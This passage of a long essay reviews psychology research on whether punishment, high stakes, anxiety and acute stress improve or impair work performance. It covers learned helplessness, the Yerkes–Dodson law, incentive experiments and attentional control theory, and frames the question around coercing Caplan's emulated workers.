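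Even in males, control leaves much of the stress response unchanged. Baratta and colleagues report that rats with and without control show the same rise in stress hormones, lose the same amount of interest in sugar water, and reduce their running equally. Punishment that a worker can control might therefore be harmful in other ways even if it does not cause helplessness.

Human brain scans give the prefrontal account some support. Wade‐Bohleber, Haugg and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, told 25 adults before each unpleasant sound whether they could influence its length. They never could, but the medial prefrontal cortex was more active when they expected control. Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021), in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*, gave pairs of people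 matched shocks and loud sounds, which only one person in each pair could end. Several regions that respond to threats were less active in the people with control, but both groups sweated about equally. Earlier studies had produced conflicting results on whether control reduces such responses.

### Avoidable and unavoidable punishment at work

Learned helplessness is an argument against coercion only when workers cannot control the punishment, or cannot tell that they can. Caplan's ems would have control if their quotas were accurate and they knew how to meet them. The dogs that could end their shocks learned the next task as well as dogs that had never had a shock. The immunisation results suggest that a ruthless owner could make workers more persistent by starting them on punishments they could reliably avoid.

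Complex work makes this harder to arrange. Suppose that a careful worker succeeds at 80% of tasks and a careless one at 60%, because luck also matters. Their boss misjudges 20% of results, in either direction, and punishes everything he takes for a failure. The careful worker gets punished for 80% of the real failures and 20% of the successes, so the probability of punishment on each task is

(0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.32.

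For the careless worker it is

(0.4 × 0.8) + (0.6 × 0.2) = 0.44.

Taking care lowers the risk of punishment by only 12 percentage points. The worker still has control by Maier and Seligman's definition, but that control would be hard to notice. If someone did ten tasks carefully and ten carelessly, there would be a 37% chance that the careful ones brought at least as many punishments as the careless ones. Many players in the pirate game failed to find the cause of their losses even though a safe choice was always available.

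The experiments on helplessness mostly compared full control with none, so they do not show whether 12 points would be enough to protect a worker. A boss could make punishment more controllable by judging results more accurately, or by punishing only things that workers fully control, such as turning up late. A worker who was already careful would still be punished on nearly a third of tasks, so making the punishment harsher would not help them.

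## Is there a best level of pressure for difficult work?

Textbooks on psychology and management often teach that people perform best under moderate pressure. They call this the Yerkes–Dodson law, after a 1908 experiment on mice. Fuller versions add that the best level of pressure is lower for harder tasks. If the law holds, an owner would gain from putting workers under some pressure, but should apply less of it as the work gets harder.

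### Forty dancing mice

Yerkes and Dodson (1908), in *The Relation of Strength of Stimulus to Rapidity of Habit-Formation*, studied how the strength of a shock affects the speed of learning. Each mouse had to choose between a white passage and a black one, which often swapped sides. If the mouse started to enter the black one, the experimenter gave it a shock. Each mouse had ten tests every morning until it chose white every time for three days in a row. Yerkes and Dodson counted how many tests each mouse took before its errors stopped.

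They varied the difficulty by changing how much light entered the passages. The more alike the two looked, the harder the choice.

| Difficulty of the choice | Mice at each shock strength | Shock strength (in units) → average tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | 135 → 82.5; 195 → 65; 255 → 50; 375 → 55; 420 → 42.5 |
| Medium | 4 | 125 → over 187; 300 → 80; 500 → 155 |
| Hard | 2 | 135 → 255; 195 → 120; 255 → 155; 375 → 195 |

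Yerkes and Dodson tested the medium-difficulty version first. The mice learned faster with shocks of 300 units than with shocks of 500, although the researchers had expected stronger shocks to speed up learning until the shocks began to injure the mice. The strongest shock worked best in the easy version, while a shock of only 195 units worked best in the hard version. Yerkes and Dodson concluded that the best shock strength falls as the task gets harder. They also noticed that mice given strong shocks chose as quickly as the others but less carefully.

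There is little data. In the easy version, two female mice that got the same 135-unit shock needed 70 and 150 tests. That 80-test difference is larger than the 75-test difference between the averages for the best and the strongest shocks in the hard version, and each of those averages comes from two mice. Yerkes and Dodson also never tried 500 units in the easy version, because they thought 420 was the strongest safe shock, so learning might have slowed at 500 units there too.

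Later animal experiments give the idea more support. Diamond, Campbell and colleagues (2007) report in *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* that Yerkes and Dodson each replicated the finding separately. In 1957 the British psychologist P. L. Broadhurst trained rats to escape from under water. Rats given an easy visual choice learned fastest under the most stress, while those given a harder one did best under an intermediate amount.

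### From shocks to arousal

The animals in these experiments were learning to avoid pain or drowning, which is very different from working to a deadline in an office. In the 1908 experiment, the shock was also both a source of pressure and a signal that the mouse had chosen wrongly.

Teigen (2017), in *En artikkel for alle årstider*, points out that psychologists in 1908 did not have the concept of arousal, meaning how alert or worked up someone is. It became popular in the 1950s, partly through Hebb (1955), who argued in *Drives and the C.N.S. (Conceptual Nervous System)* that performance rises with arousal up to a point and then falls. His single hump-shaped curve left out the difficulty of the task, and he did not cite Yerkes and Dodson for it. From the 1960s, other writers began calling his curve the Yerkes–Dodson law anyway. Over the years they replaced the shock with drive, motivation,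 anxiety or stress, and the speed of learning with problem solving, memory or coping.

In 1994, Teigen described these changes in a critical history of the law. He later found that half of the earliest citations of that history used it as evidence that the law was "well established".

Diamond and colleagues think the original version is worth keeping and Hebb's is not. They argue that if strong emotion always impaired the mind, people would not form vivid, lasting memories of assassinations and terrorist attacks. This is a good objection to Hebb's single curve, but it is weaker support for the original's claim about difficulty, because remembering a shocking event is not obviously an easy task. Diamond and colleagues accept that difficulty is hard to define objectively. One proposal is that emotion narrows attention and so harms tasks that depend on many cues. Researchers could at least count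 those cues in advance.

### Why almost any result fits the curve

Suppose that performance follows a simple hump,

performance = 100 − (pressure − best pressure)²,

and that an experimenter compares pressures of 3 and 7. If the best pressure is 8, performance rises from 75 to 99. If it is 2, performance falls from 99 to 75, and if it is 5, performance is 96 both times. So whether pressure helps, harms or does nothing, someone who locates the peak afterwards can say that the result fits. The psychologist Peter Hancock wrote that the curve "never saw a data set it could not explain" (quoted by Teigen).

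A proper test needs at least three levels of pressure and two of difficulty, with a prediction made beforehand about which way the peak in performance will move as difficulty changes. Few studies of work come close to this. *Cold comfort firm* (Corbett, 2013) cites a review by Muse, Harris and Feild of research on job stress and performance from 1975 to 2000. Only two papers, or 4% of the sample, supported a peak at moderate stress, while 46% found that performance fell as stress rose. But many of the studies could not have detected a peak, because their questionnaires had no questions about boredom or having too little to do, and the people surveyed were often in very stressful jobs, such as nursing and policing.

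*A meta-analysis of work demand stressors and job performance* also found that every stressor it covered, including job insecurity, was associated with worse performance on average. Unclear roles and obstacles in the work situation had two of the strongest associations. Both would hold people back even if they stayed calm, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of fear.

The best recent evidence that performance typically peaks at moderate arousal comes from pupils, which widen as arousal rises. Beerendonk, Mejías and colleagues report in *Adaptive arousal regulation* that pupil studies in humans and mice have confirmed this pattern. An earlier paper, *A disinhibitory circuit mechanism explains a general principle of peak performance*, had called the human evidence "mixed at best" before presenting its own pupil data. This research mostly concerns quick judgements about sights and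 sounds, and natural changes in arousal over seconds or minutes. *Tracing Pupils and Performance*, a 2026 conference poster, adds that the relationship depends on whether researchers look at faster or slower changes. None of these studies shows how a month of threats from an employer would affect a programmer.

*Arousal state affects perceptual decision-making by modulating hierarchical sensory processing* suggests why difficulty might matter. It describes an artificial neural network for vision with an adjustable "gain", which sets how strongly its units respond to their inputs. The network did best on easy images at high gain and on difficult ones at medium gain. Performance on easy images seemed to rise steadily only over a limited range of gain, which is a reason to suspect that Yerkes and Dodson's curve for the easy task would also have turned down over a wider range. The network produces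 this pattern without fear, so the pattern alone is not evidence that fear causes it.

### Very large rewards

If high stakes are harmful in themselves, a huge bonus should impair difficult work much as a threat does. Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues (2009), in *Large Stakes and Big Mistakes*, tested this in India and the United States. They were looking for choking under pressure, in which people who badly want to do well do worse as a result. (Their 2005 working paper cites the Yerkes–Dodson law as one about arousal, and describes the mice as rats.)

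The working paper reports that 87 people in a rural Indian town played six games. The games included fitting nine metal quarter circles into a frame, repeating a sequence of coloured lights, recalling the last three digits of a list, and steering a ball through a maze. The researchers paid 4, 40 or 400 rupees for a "very good" score on a game, depending on the group. The largest prize was close to the 495 rupees that an average person in rural India spent in a month.

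| | 4 rupees | 40 rupees | 400 rupees |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very good" scores, all six games | 25.6% | 22.2% | 6.3% |
| "Very good" scores, fitting the quarter circles | 25.0% | 33.3% | 0% |
| "Very good" scores, repeating the lights | 32.1% | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| Share of possible earnings, all six games | 35.4% | 36.7% | 19.5% |

Raising the prize from 4 to 40 rupees made little difference overall, and raising it to 400 made people perform worse, so there was no clear peak in performance at the middle prize. People also got worse at steering a ball, so the harm wasn't confined to thinking. But the largest prize had no significant effect in a game of throwing balls at a target.

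Ariely and colleagues then gave 24 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology two tasks, each with a top prize of either $30 or $300. One was to find pairs of numbers that added up to ten, and the other was to press two keys alternately as fast as possible. With the larger prize, the students did better at pressing keys and worse at adding. The money apparently made them try harder, but the extra effort didn't help with the adding.

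In a third experiment, 39 people at the University of Chicago worked on anagrams, sometimes alone and sometimes standing in front of the others. They solved an average of 1.16 out of three in private and 0.67 in public, a drop of 42%. They earned 33 cents per anagram in both cases, so pay cannot explain the drop. Embarrassment is a plausible cause, though standing in front of a group may also be more distracting.

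A later and much larger experiment found no such harm from money. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi reasoning problems that tend to produce predictable mistakes, such as relying on a misleading first intuition. The highest prizes were a hundred times the usual laboratory payment and more than a month's income. With these prizes, the students took 40% longer to respond, and their answers improved slightly or not at all.

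The tasks may explain the difference. Extra care can help with a trick question but does little for someone steering a ball, and taking longer doesn't help when the time limit is two minutes. The Nairobi result also isn't a clear success for high stakes, because people who take 40% longer to give answers of the same quality produce about 29% fewer per hour.

Neither experiment can separate the effects of high stakes from those of fear. People in the Indian town could only win money, but someone about to miss out on a month's spending may well be afraid. An experimenter could promise one group 400 rupees for success and give another group 400 rupees to hand back if they fail. Both groups would have the same amount at stake, so a difference in performance would come from the threat of loss.

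### Challenge and threat

Another way to separate fear from high stakes is to ask whether people think they can cope. Psychologists say people are in a challenge state when they judge that their resources, such as skill, knowledge and help from others, at least match the demands of the situation, and in a threat state when the demands seem greater. Most people fall somewhere between the two.

Arousal is high in both challenge and threat states, but the body responds differently. *The effects of challenge and threat states on performance outcomes* (Hase, Nietschke and colleagues, 2025) explains that in a challenge state the heart pumps more blood and the blood vessels widen. In a threat state the vessels tighten, the heart pumps little more than usual or even less, and the hormone cortisol prolongs the response. If the theory is right, two equally aroused people can perform differently, so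 a single curve relating arousal to performance could not describe them both.

Hase and colleagues combined 62 studies from 2017 to 2024, with 7,418 participants. People closer to a challenge state performed better in several fields, including education and sport, but the effects were small. With a d of 0.2, for example, the average person in a challenge state would do better than about 58% of people in a threat state.

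Even this small difference may overstate what a change of state would achieve, because skilled people have good reason to judge that they can cope and would perform better even without that judgement. Experiments that put people into one state or the other avoid this problem, but their results conflict. In one, every elite junior cricketer whose instructions encouraged a challenge state succeeded at a batting task, compared with one player in the threat group. In another, esports players trained for two weeks to see stress differently, and the researchers found no relationship between the players' states and their performance. The esports result deserves more weight, because the sample was relatively large and the researchers registered their plan in advance. Hase and colleagues also note a failed attempt to replicate an influential study that linked these states to batting over a whole season.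 They warn of possible publication bias, since journals are less likely to print studies that find no effect.

In one study, elite footballers whose hearts barely reacted to a match played worse than those in either a challenge or a threat state. This fits the old idea that too little pressure is bad for performance.

A terrible penalty can turn a challenge into a threat even when the task stays the same, because danger is one of the demands that people weigh against their resources. A programmer with a 95% chance of finishing on time might feel confident if the penalty were a lost bonus, but terrified if it were torture. Caplan's ems could therefore be in a threat state even though their owner would know from testing copies that the quotas were achievable.

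## How do fear and worry change attention?

Fear changes what people notice, so a frightened person may do worse even when working as hard as usual. In *The effect of emotion on cue utilization and the organization of behavior*, the psychologist Easterbrook (1959) reviewed earlier experiments and argued that strong emotion reduces the number of cues a person or animal uses. A cue is any information that could guide what they do. For a driver, it might be a road sign or the brake lights of the car ahead.

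Suppose a driver takes in ten cues, of which four matter for driving safely and six, such as billboards, do not. If fear cuts the cues to four and the irrelevant ones go first, the driver loses only distractions and should drive better. If it then cuts them to two, the driver will miss cues that matter. Narrowing helps on a task with one relevant cue until only that cue is left, but on a task that needs eight of the ten, it starts to do harm when a third cue is lost. Easterbrook could therefore explain why performance might rise and then fall with pressure, and why it might peak earlier on harder tasks. In passages that Diamond and colleagues quote, he wrote that there seems to be a best range of cues for each task, and that emotion severely disrupts only the most demanding tasks.

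This account assumes that fear removes irrelevant cues first. If it removed cues at random, cutting them from ten to five would on average remove two of the four that matter to the driver. Easterbrook thought that people keep the cues most central to the task, but someone facing an unfamiliar problem may not know which cues those are. The early benefit is therefore more likely in routine work.

Later writers usually attributed the narrowing of attention to arousal. Sørensen and Barratt (2014), in *Is threat the only modulator of attentional selectivity?*, point out that Easterbrook wrote of a drive to withdraw, and they discuss an experiment that seems to count against the arousal explanation. The cause would matter to an employer, because an exciting prize should narrow attention just as a threat does if the cause is arousal, but should be safer if the cause is the urge to get away.

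### Does attention really narrow?

Researchers often test the hypothesis by giving people two tasks at once. The main task, such as steering a simulated car, is in the middle of their view and needs constant attention. The second involves occasional signals near the edge. Anxious people did worse on the second task in most of these experiments, according to *Anxiety and Cognitive Performance* (Eysenck, Derakshan and colleagues, 2007).

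That result is consistent with narrower attention, but also with less attention overall, since people who cannot manage both tasks tend to protect the main one. In one of the driving experiments, anxious drivers looked towards the edges far more often than other drivers when distractions appeared there, which is the opposite of tunnel vision.

Six other experiments, from 1968 to 1989, found no narrowing of attention, and most found something like the opposite. In all six, the secondary material was at least as noticeable as the main material. Two used drawings of animals as the main task and drawings of household objects as the secondary material. People who were anxious about tests remembered the animals worse than others did, and the household objects better. In another experiment, people briefly saw seven items at different distances from the point they were looking at, and anxious people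 recalled more of the furthest ones. Two more used electric shocks or unsettling music to make people anxious. When items appeared in the centre and at the edge at the same time, these people were much less likely than others to notice the central one first.

Eysenck and colleagues conclude that anxiety draws attention to whatever stands out, wherever it is. This explains both sets of results, but they judged what had stood out after the experiments were over, and they acknowledge that nobody had systematically varied how much things stood out. As with the Yerkes–Dodson curve, someone who knows the results can usually make the explanation fit them.

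### Weapon focus

The most familiar example of narrowed attention is weapon focus, the tendency of witnesses to remember less about a criminal who is holding a weapon. *Oculomotor Examination of the Weapon Focus Effect* describes the experiment that first demonstrated it. People watched slides in which the criminal held either a gun or a cheque. Those who saw the gun looked at it more than the others looked at the cheque, made more mistakes when describing the criminal, and were less likely to pick him out from photographs.

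Later experiments mostly confirmed the effect on memory but cast doubt on fear as the main cause. According to *Is a knife the same as a plunger?*, meta-analyses (combined analyses of many studies) found that harmless but unusual objects impair memory about as much as weapons do. In one experiment, a knitting needle impaired people's memory of a man more than a knife did, but the knife impaired their memory of a woman more. Threat may still play a part, because an experiment that varied both threat and unusualness found that each impaired memory independently.

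A weapon's effect on where people look also depends on how the scene is shown. Körner, Faul and Nuthmann (2023), in *Revisiting the role of attention in the "weapon focus effect"*, showed people a robbery by a man holding either a gun or a phone. In slide shows, the gun drew more looks than the phone. In videos, which are closer to real life, the gun did not seem to change how long people looked at the robber.

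People watching slides or videos are in no danger, so these experiments are weak evidence about real victims, let alone about threatened workers. Real events are also hard to interpret. *Myths of trauma memory* explains that a horrific sight can both draw attention to itself and cause the emotion, so the emotion may not be what narrowed attention.

### Attentional control theory

Eysenck and colleagues proposed attentional control theory to explain how anxiety affects tasks unrelated to the threat. The theory distinguishes two systems of attention. The goal-directed system follows a person's plans, as when someone searches a crowd for a friend's red coat. The stimulus-driven system responds to whatever stands out, such as a sudden shout. Anxiety shifts the balance towards the stimulus-driven system, because concentrating on one thing is unsafe when a threat could come from anywhere. This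 is close to the opposite of Easterbrook's view that arousal narrows attention.

The theory predicts that this shift mainly harms two executive functions, cognitive flexibility and inhibition (which in this theory includes ignoring distractions). Updating, or replacing old information in working memory with new, depends less on controlling attention, so anxiety should impair it only under stress.

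The theory also predicts that anxiety will help when the most obvious response is the right one. Three early experiments on learning word pairs fit this prediction. In some lists, each word was paired with the one it most readily brought to mind, as "table" might be with "chair". Anxious people learned these lists better than others did. When the experimenters swapped the partners so that the obvious answer was wrong, anxious people did worse.

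Distractions can also come from inside the mind. Someone who keeps thinking "I'll be punished if this is wrong" is using working memory that the task needs. Worry seems to consist mainly of silent speech (Spalding and Nicholls, 2021, *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention*), so it should interfere most with tasks that involve words.

If worry takes up working memory, it should affect people in much the same way as a second task. Two studies that used the same test of analogies support this. In the first, people who had undergone a stressful procedure relied more on what items looked like and less on how the items were related. In the second, people who had to do another demanding task at the same time did the same. Much skilled work depends on seeing such relations, as when a programmer recognises that two faults in different parts of a program have the same cause.

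### The same score at a higher cost

Worry also makes people try harder, because doing well is one way to end the anxiety. The extra effort can hide the harm worry does. Eysenck and colleagues therefore separate effectiveness, which is the quality of the work, from efficiency, which is the quality relative to the time and effort it took. They predict that anxiety will reduce efficiency first.

Suppose Ben and Ada each get 18 of 20 addition problems right. Ben is calm and takes 9 minutes. Ada is worried about being punished, keeps losing her place, and takes 12. An employer who looks only at their scores will see no difference, but Ada produces 25% fewer correct answers per minute (1.5 to Ben's 2).

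Now suppose they also have to remember some letters while adding. In made-up units, each has 10 units of working memory. The addition takes 4, each letter takes 1, and Ada's worry takes 2.

| | Ben needs | Ada needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition alone | 4 | 6 | Both cope |
| Addition and two letters | 6 | 8 | Both cope |
| Addition and six letters | 10 | 12 | Ada makes mistakes |

Ashcraft and Kirk found in a 2001 experiment that people who were anxious about mathematics did worse than others at addition when they had to remember six letters, but not when they had to remember two.

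Some experiments show how people compensate for the effects of anxiety. When anxious readers knew that someone was evaluating them, they looked back at earlier text more often than other readers did. When the experimenters prevented readers from looking back, the anxious readers spoke the words to themselves more instead. When they could do either, they understood the text as well as the other readers.

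In two experiments in *Anxiety, Inhibition, Efficiency, and Effectiveness*, people had to look away from a cue, which meant overriding the urge to look at it. Anxious people took longer than others to look away, especially when the cue was threatening, but made no more errors. When the task was to look at the cue, anxious people did as well as others.

Paying for good performance has generally helped anxious people less than calm ones, perhaps because anxious people are already using most of the effort they have. If so, an owner would gain little by adding incentives on top of fear. But the evidence for this extra effort is mixed. Anxious people often report trying harder, but heart and circulation measurements during tasks have typically shown no difference.

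### How large is the link?

In 2016 Tim Moran combined 177 samples totaling 22,061 people and found that more anxious people did worse on tests of working memory. The effect size was g = −0.33, which puts the average anxious person at about the 37th percentile of calm people. That is equivalent to a correlation of about −0.16, so differences in anxiety would account for less than 3% of the variation in scores.

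Moran found the effect in verbal and spatial working memory but not in purely visual memory. The idea that worry is silent speech fits the verbal result more easily than the spatial one. Spalding and Nicholls add that researchers have studied visual memory relatively little, so they may have missed an effect there.

Another review, *A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control*, covered 58 studies with 8,292 people and found a larger difference (g = −0.58). As the theory predicts, the deficits were in efficiency rather than effectiveness, affected inhibition and switching but not updating, and were larger when the task was demanding. But in some of the studies, people rated their own attention, and such ratings may exaggerate the problem. National Elf Service's *Social anxiety and executive functioning* notes that people with social anxiety disorder often report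 more difficulty than they show in tests.

The two reviews partly conflict. Moran's tests included some that attentional control theory classes as updating, such as reading several sentences and then recalling the last word of each. The theory predicts that anxiety will not affect these tests under calm conditions, and many individual experiments found no effect. But those experiments may have been too small. With 30 people in each group, an experiment has only about a one in four chance of detecting a true difference of 0.33. Some experiments in which anxious people were slower but apparently just as accurate may also have been too small to detect a real loss of accuracy.

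Results for diagnosed anxiety disorders are even less consistent. *Working memory and inhibitory control deficits in children with ADHD* summarises several meta-analyses of children with these disorders. One found a small impairment in working memory (d = −0.24). Another found that the children responded more slowly on tests of inhibition (d = −0.27) but were no less accurate. It also found that they were more accurate than other children on tests of working memory (d = 0.38).

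### The theory after the brain scans

*A neurocognitive account of attentional control theory* (Eysenck, Moser and colleagues, 2023) revises the theory to take account of brain imaging. It now gives the central role to worry rather than to trait anxiety, the lasting tendency to become anxious. In one study, people who worried more had more activity in brain regions that control attention, but trait anxiety was not linked to this activity. Neither worry nor trait anxiety predicted how well people did the task.

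The revision also weakens a central claim of the 2007 theory, that anxiety increases activity in the brain network responsible for stimulus-driven attention. Eysenck and colleagues found little evidence for this. They now emphasise the default mode network, a group of regions that is active when the mind wanders and usually becomes less active during a demanding task. Worry may keep this network active and so delay activity in the regions needed for the task. Other regions then detect conflicts and errors and bring in extra control. If this is right, anxious people would concentrate poorly at the start of a task and compensate later.

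Brain scans of anxious people can be interpreted in different ways. In some studies, anxious people who performed as well as others had more activity in the prefrontal cortex, which researchers took as a sign of extra effort. In other studies they had less, which researchers took as a sign of poor control. Eysenck and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how demanding the task is, but they accept that the usual scanning method is too slow to show the order of events. They also call the old idea of a single, overall efficiency oversimplified.

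### Does anxiety cause the difference?

Most of this research compares people with high and low trait anxiety instead of making people anxious. As *Relationships between Anxiety, Attention, and Reading Comprehension in Children* points out, a difference between the groups could reflect either a lasting difference in how they think or how anxious they felt during the test. Only the second explanation would suggest that frightening a calm worker would do the same harm.

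Poor control of attention may also cause anxiety, since people who cannot shut out a worry spend more time worrying. The 2023 revision cites several studies in which training attention or working memory reduced anxiety. In one, anxious people watched a measure of their brain activity and learned to strengthen the connection between two regions involved in attention. Their anxiety fell more than that of people who received sham training.

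Experiments that change the situation are better evidence about what pressure does. In a 2006 experiment by Eysenck and Payne, people had to mentally move letters forward through the alphabet, so "BH" plus four became "FL". They also had to respond quickly to occasional signals, and slow responses would show that they had little spare capacity. Anxious and calm people did equally well with the letters. But when people were told they were being evaluated, the anxious ones responded to the signals more slowly than before, while the calm ones responded faster.

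Other experiments that added pressure had conflicting results. In one, anxious people did better than calm people on a test of working memory when there was no competition, but competing at a video game lowered the anxious people's scores. In another, anxious and calm people did equally well even when an experimenter watched them closely and told them they were failing.

*Context-specific allocation of attentional control in anxiety and uncontrollability* (Bukowski, Vaquero and colleagues, 2026) tested how an anxious personality and a lack of control affect attention. In the first experiment, 54 students reported which way an arrow was pointing while the arrows on either side sometimes pointed the other way. These misleading arrows were more common in one part of the screen. Anxious and calm students both learned to concentrate harder there, but the anxious students had trouble adjusting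 when the experimenters reversed the pattern. With so few students, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least d = 0.69. In a second experiment, people who had just experienced a lack of control showed no sign of learning the original pattern. The second experiment gives stronger evidence of a cause because the experimenters decided who would lack control.

Moran's −0.33 is therefore a poor estimate of what a threat would do to an average worker. Eysenck and Payne's results suggest that the effect depends heavily on whom the owner threatens. Trait anxiety is closely related to neuroticism, and Hanson reported that docile people tend to be neurotic. If he is right, an owner who followed Caplan's plan and copied the most docile workers might pick the ones whose attention suffers most under threat.

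## What does acute stress do to working memory and flexible thinking?

Experimenters can put a random half of their volunteers under stress for a few minutes and then test how well everyone thinks, rather than comparing anxious people with calm ones. The results suggest that acute stress often impairs working memory somewhat, though not in every task or group. The evidence that it impairs flexible thinking is weaker.

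### How experimenters cause stress

The standard way to cause psychological stress is the Trier Social Stress Test. Volunteers spend five minutes preparing a speech for a pretend job interview, five minutes giving it, and five minutes doing mental arithmetic, such as counting down from 1,022 in steps of 13 (Mikneviciute, Ballhausen and colleagues, 2022, *Does older adults' cognition particularly suffer from stress?*). Two experimenters in lab coats watch them with blank expressions. The comparison group does something similar but easier, such as reading quietly and counting, with no panel.

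Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, stressed volunteers by having them hold a hand in 2°C water for up to three minutes while an experimenter watched, criticised and filmed them. About a third (29 of 88) took their hands out early. The comparison group used lukewarm water, and nobody watched them.

A third method is to threaten people with electric shocks while they work. Vytal, Cornwell and colleagues (2013), in *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition*, attached electrodes to each volunteer's wrist and adjusted the shock until the person found it highly uncomfortable but tolerable. Signals on the screen showed whether a shock could come. Each person worked both under threat and in safety, so differences in ability could not distort the comparison.

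Threatening people with shocks comes closest to what Caplan's ems would face, because the danger lasts as long as the work does. After a mock interview, people may still feel tense, but they have nothing more to fear from the panel.

### Tests of memory and switching

Many of these experiments measure working memory with the n-back task. People see a series of letters or numbers and report whether each one matches the one n places earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters K, R, K, M, the third letter is a match because it is the same as the first. People have to remember the last two letters, compare each new letter with the older of the two, and then drop that older letter. With a larger n, they have to remember more items at once.

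Tests of cognitive flexibility make people alternate between rules. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Acute Stress Impacts Executive‐Social Function*, showed people single digits in red or blue. If the digit was red, they had to report whether it was odd or even, and if it was blue, whether it was below or above 5. People are slower just after the rule changes, and the delay is the switch cost:

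switch cost = average time when the rule changes − average time when it stays the same.

Someone who takes 900 milliseconds to respond after a change of task and 750 otherwise has a switch cost of 150 milliseconds. If stress makes thinking less flexible, the switch cost should rise.

### The main meta-analysis

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) combined the results of 53 studies and found that stress impaired working memory and cognitive flexibility. Stress had mixed effects on inhibition, improving people's ability to hold back an action but not their ability to ignore distractions. Several of the effects also depended on other factors, such as the volunteers' sex.

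Roos and colleagues objected in 2017 that the analysis pooled tests that were too different. For example, it counted the Stroop test, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word, as a test of holding back an action, but they thought it might belong with tests of ignoring distractions. They also objected that some of the studies had not shown a rise in the stress hormone cortisol, so the volunteers in them may not have been under much stress. One of those studies had the largest sample and the largest benefit of any study on holding back actions.

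In their reply, *Balancing precision with inclusivity in meta-analyses*, Shields and Yonelinas repeated the analysis without the disputed studies. When they left out the study with the largest benefit, stress still improved people's ability to hold back actions (g = 0.20). When they left out the Stroop test, the estimate was almost the same, but only four studies remained and the result was no longer statistically significant. Overall, results were similar whether or not studies had shown a rise in cortisol.

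With one doubtful study excluded, acute stress impaired cognitive flexibility by g = −0.34, about as large as the working memory gap Moran found between anxious and calm people. But the result was only just significant (p = 0.043), so the true effect could be anywhere from almost zero to about twice that size.

Shields and Yonelinas argued that different tests of inhibition draw on a shared ability, and that pooling them shows what stress does to that ability. They did not claim that stress affects every test in the same way. This is a reasonable defence of the analysis, but pooling makes the results less useful to an employer, because a job may depend on several abilities and stress could improve one while impairing another. Even a single test can give opposite results. Schwabe and colleagues found in 2013 that stress made people better at cancelling an action they had already begun, while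 Roos and colleagues found in 2017 that it made them worse. Shields and Yonelinas could not explain the difference.

### Newer results

Guo and colleagues gave 86 male students a set of tests. At least a week later, the students went through either a group version of the Trier Social Stress Test or an easy substitute, then repeated the tests. On a 3-back working memory task, the students given the easy substitute improved with practice, but the stressed students did not. Stress had no significant effect on switch costs, which fell with practice overall.

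Neither result is strong evidence. The difference in 3-back accuracy was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it was the only clear effect among ten measures. If stress had affected none of them and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still have been 40%. The experiment was also too small to rule out an effect on flexibility. If the true effect were −0.34, a simple comparison of two groups this size would detect it only about 36% of the time, though measuring everyone beforehand, as Guo and colleagues did, improves the odds somewhat. *Acute Stress Attenuates Cognitive Flexibility in Males Only* had reported an impairment in men, so testing only men cannot explain the different result here.

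Stress may even briefly help people switch between tasks. In *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching*, 40 people looked either towards a target or in the opposite direction, changing rule after every second trial. Before the Trier test, they were slower to look towards the target if they had just looked away from one. Immediately after the test, this delay was no longer detectable, although the researchers had expected it to grow. It returned after further rest or exercise. Practice could explain why the delay disappeared but not why it came back. But the experiment had no unstressed group, so something other than stress could have caused both changes.

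Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, also found a benefit they had not predicted. In their version of the Trier test, a psychologist and a flight instructor questioned 21 male pilots about aviation. These pilots then got 95% of answers right on a 1-back task, compared with 92% for 21 unstressed pilots. The groups did not differ significantly on a harder 2-back task, or on a 0-back task that only required them to remember the first number. A second measure of accuracy, which accounts for guessing habits, did not confirm the benefit. The safest conclusion is that the stressful interview did not obviously harm these pilots' working memory.

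Older people may also be less vulnerable. Mikneviciute and colleagues reviewed experiments on healthy adults whose average age was at least 60. Stress was associated with slightly better working memory (g = 0.16, 95% confidence interval −0.01 to 0.33). They describe this as an enhancement, but the interval includes zero. Their estimate for executive functions, which they treated separately from working memory, was close to zero (g = 0.07), but its interval (−0.31 to 0.46) is consistent with a moderate effect in either direction.

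One possible reason is that older brains have fewer and less sensitive cortisol receptors. Another is that older people tend to manage their emotions better. If the second explanation is right, experienced workers might cope with threats better than the young adults in most of this research. An owner who could copy any worker might then choose to copy older ones.

### Working under threat of shock

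Vytal and colleagues tested whether a threat does more harm as a task gets harder. Twenty-four adults did 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks with letters in one session. In another, they did the same tasks with the position of a star, which could appear in four places. They received twelve shocks in each session, all during the periods of threat.

The threat made people less accurate at remembering letters in the 1-back and 2-back tasks but not in the 3-back task. It made them less accurate at remembering positions at every level of difficulty. They responded about as quickly under threat as in safety, so they did not lose accuracy by answering faster. People whose anxiety rose more under threat also tended to lose more accuracy.

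The result for letters is nearly the opposite of what attentional control theory predicts, which is that speed suffers before accuracy and that demanding tasks suffer most. Vytal and colleagues propose that a hard verbal task leaves no room for worry. In support, they found that people blinked less strongly at sudden noises during harder tasks, which suggests they were less afraid. Memory for positions may suffer however hard the task is, because a frightened person is also watching for danger, which uses some of the same mental resources.

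If this explanation is right, a frightened programmer might make more mistakes on routine code than on a difficult problem that takes all their attention. But a more recent paper, *Verbal and Visuospatial Working Memory Performance During the CO2 Challenge* (Dunger, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), found a different pattern. Thirty young adults breathed air with 7.5% carbon dioxide for 20 minutes, which made them anxious, and breathed ordinary air on another day. Each time, they repeated lists of digits and sequences of positions that grew longer until they failed.

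| Task (score out of 16) | Ordinary air | Carbon dioxide | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits in the order given | 10.53 | 10.00 | −5% (not significant) |
| Digits in reverse | 8.70 | 7.27 | −16% |
| Digits from lowest to highest | 9.27 | 7.87 | −15% |
| Positions in the order given | 9.77 | 8.17 | −16% |
| Positions in reverse | 8.77 | 7.33 | −16% |

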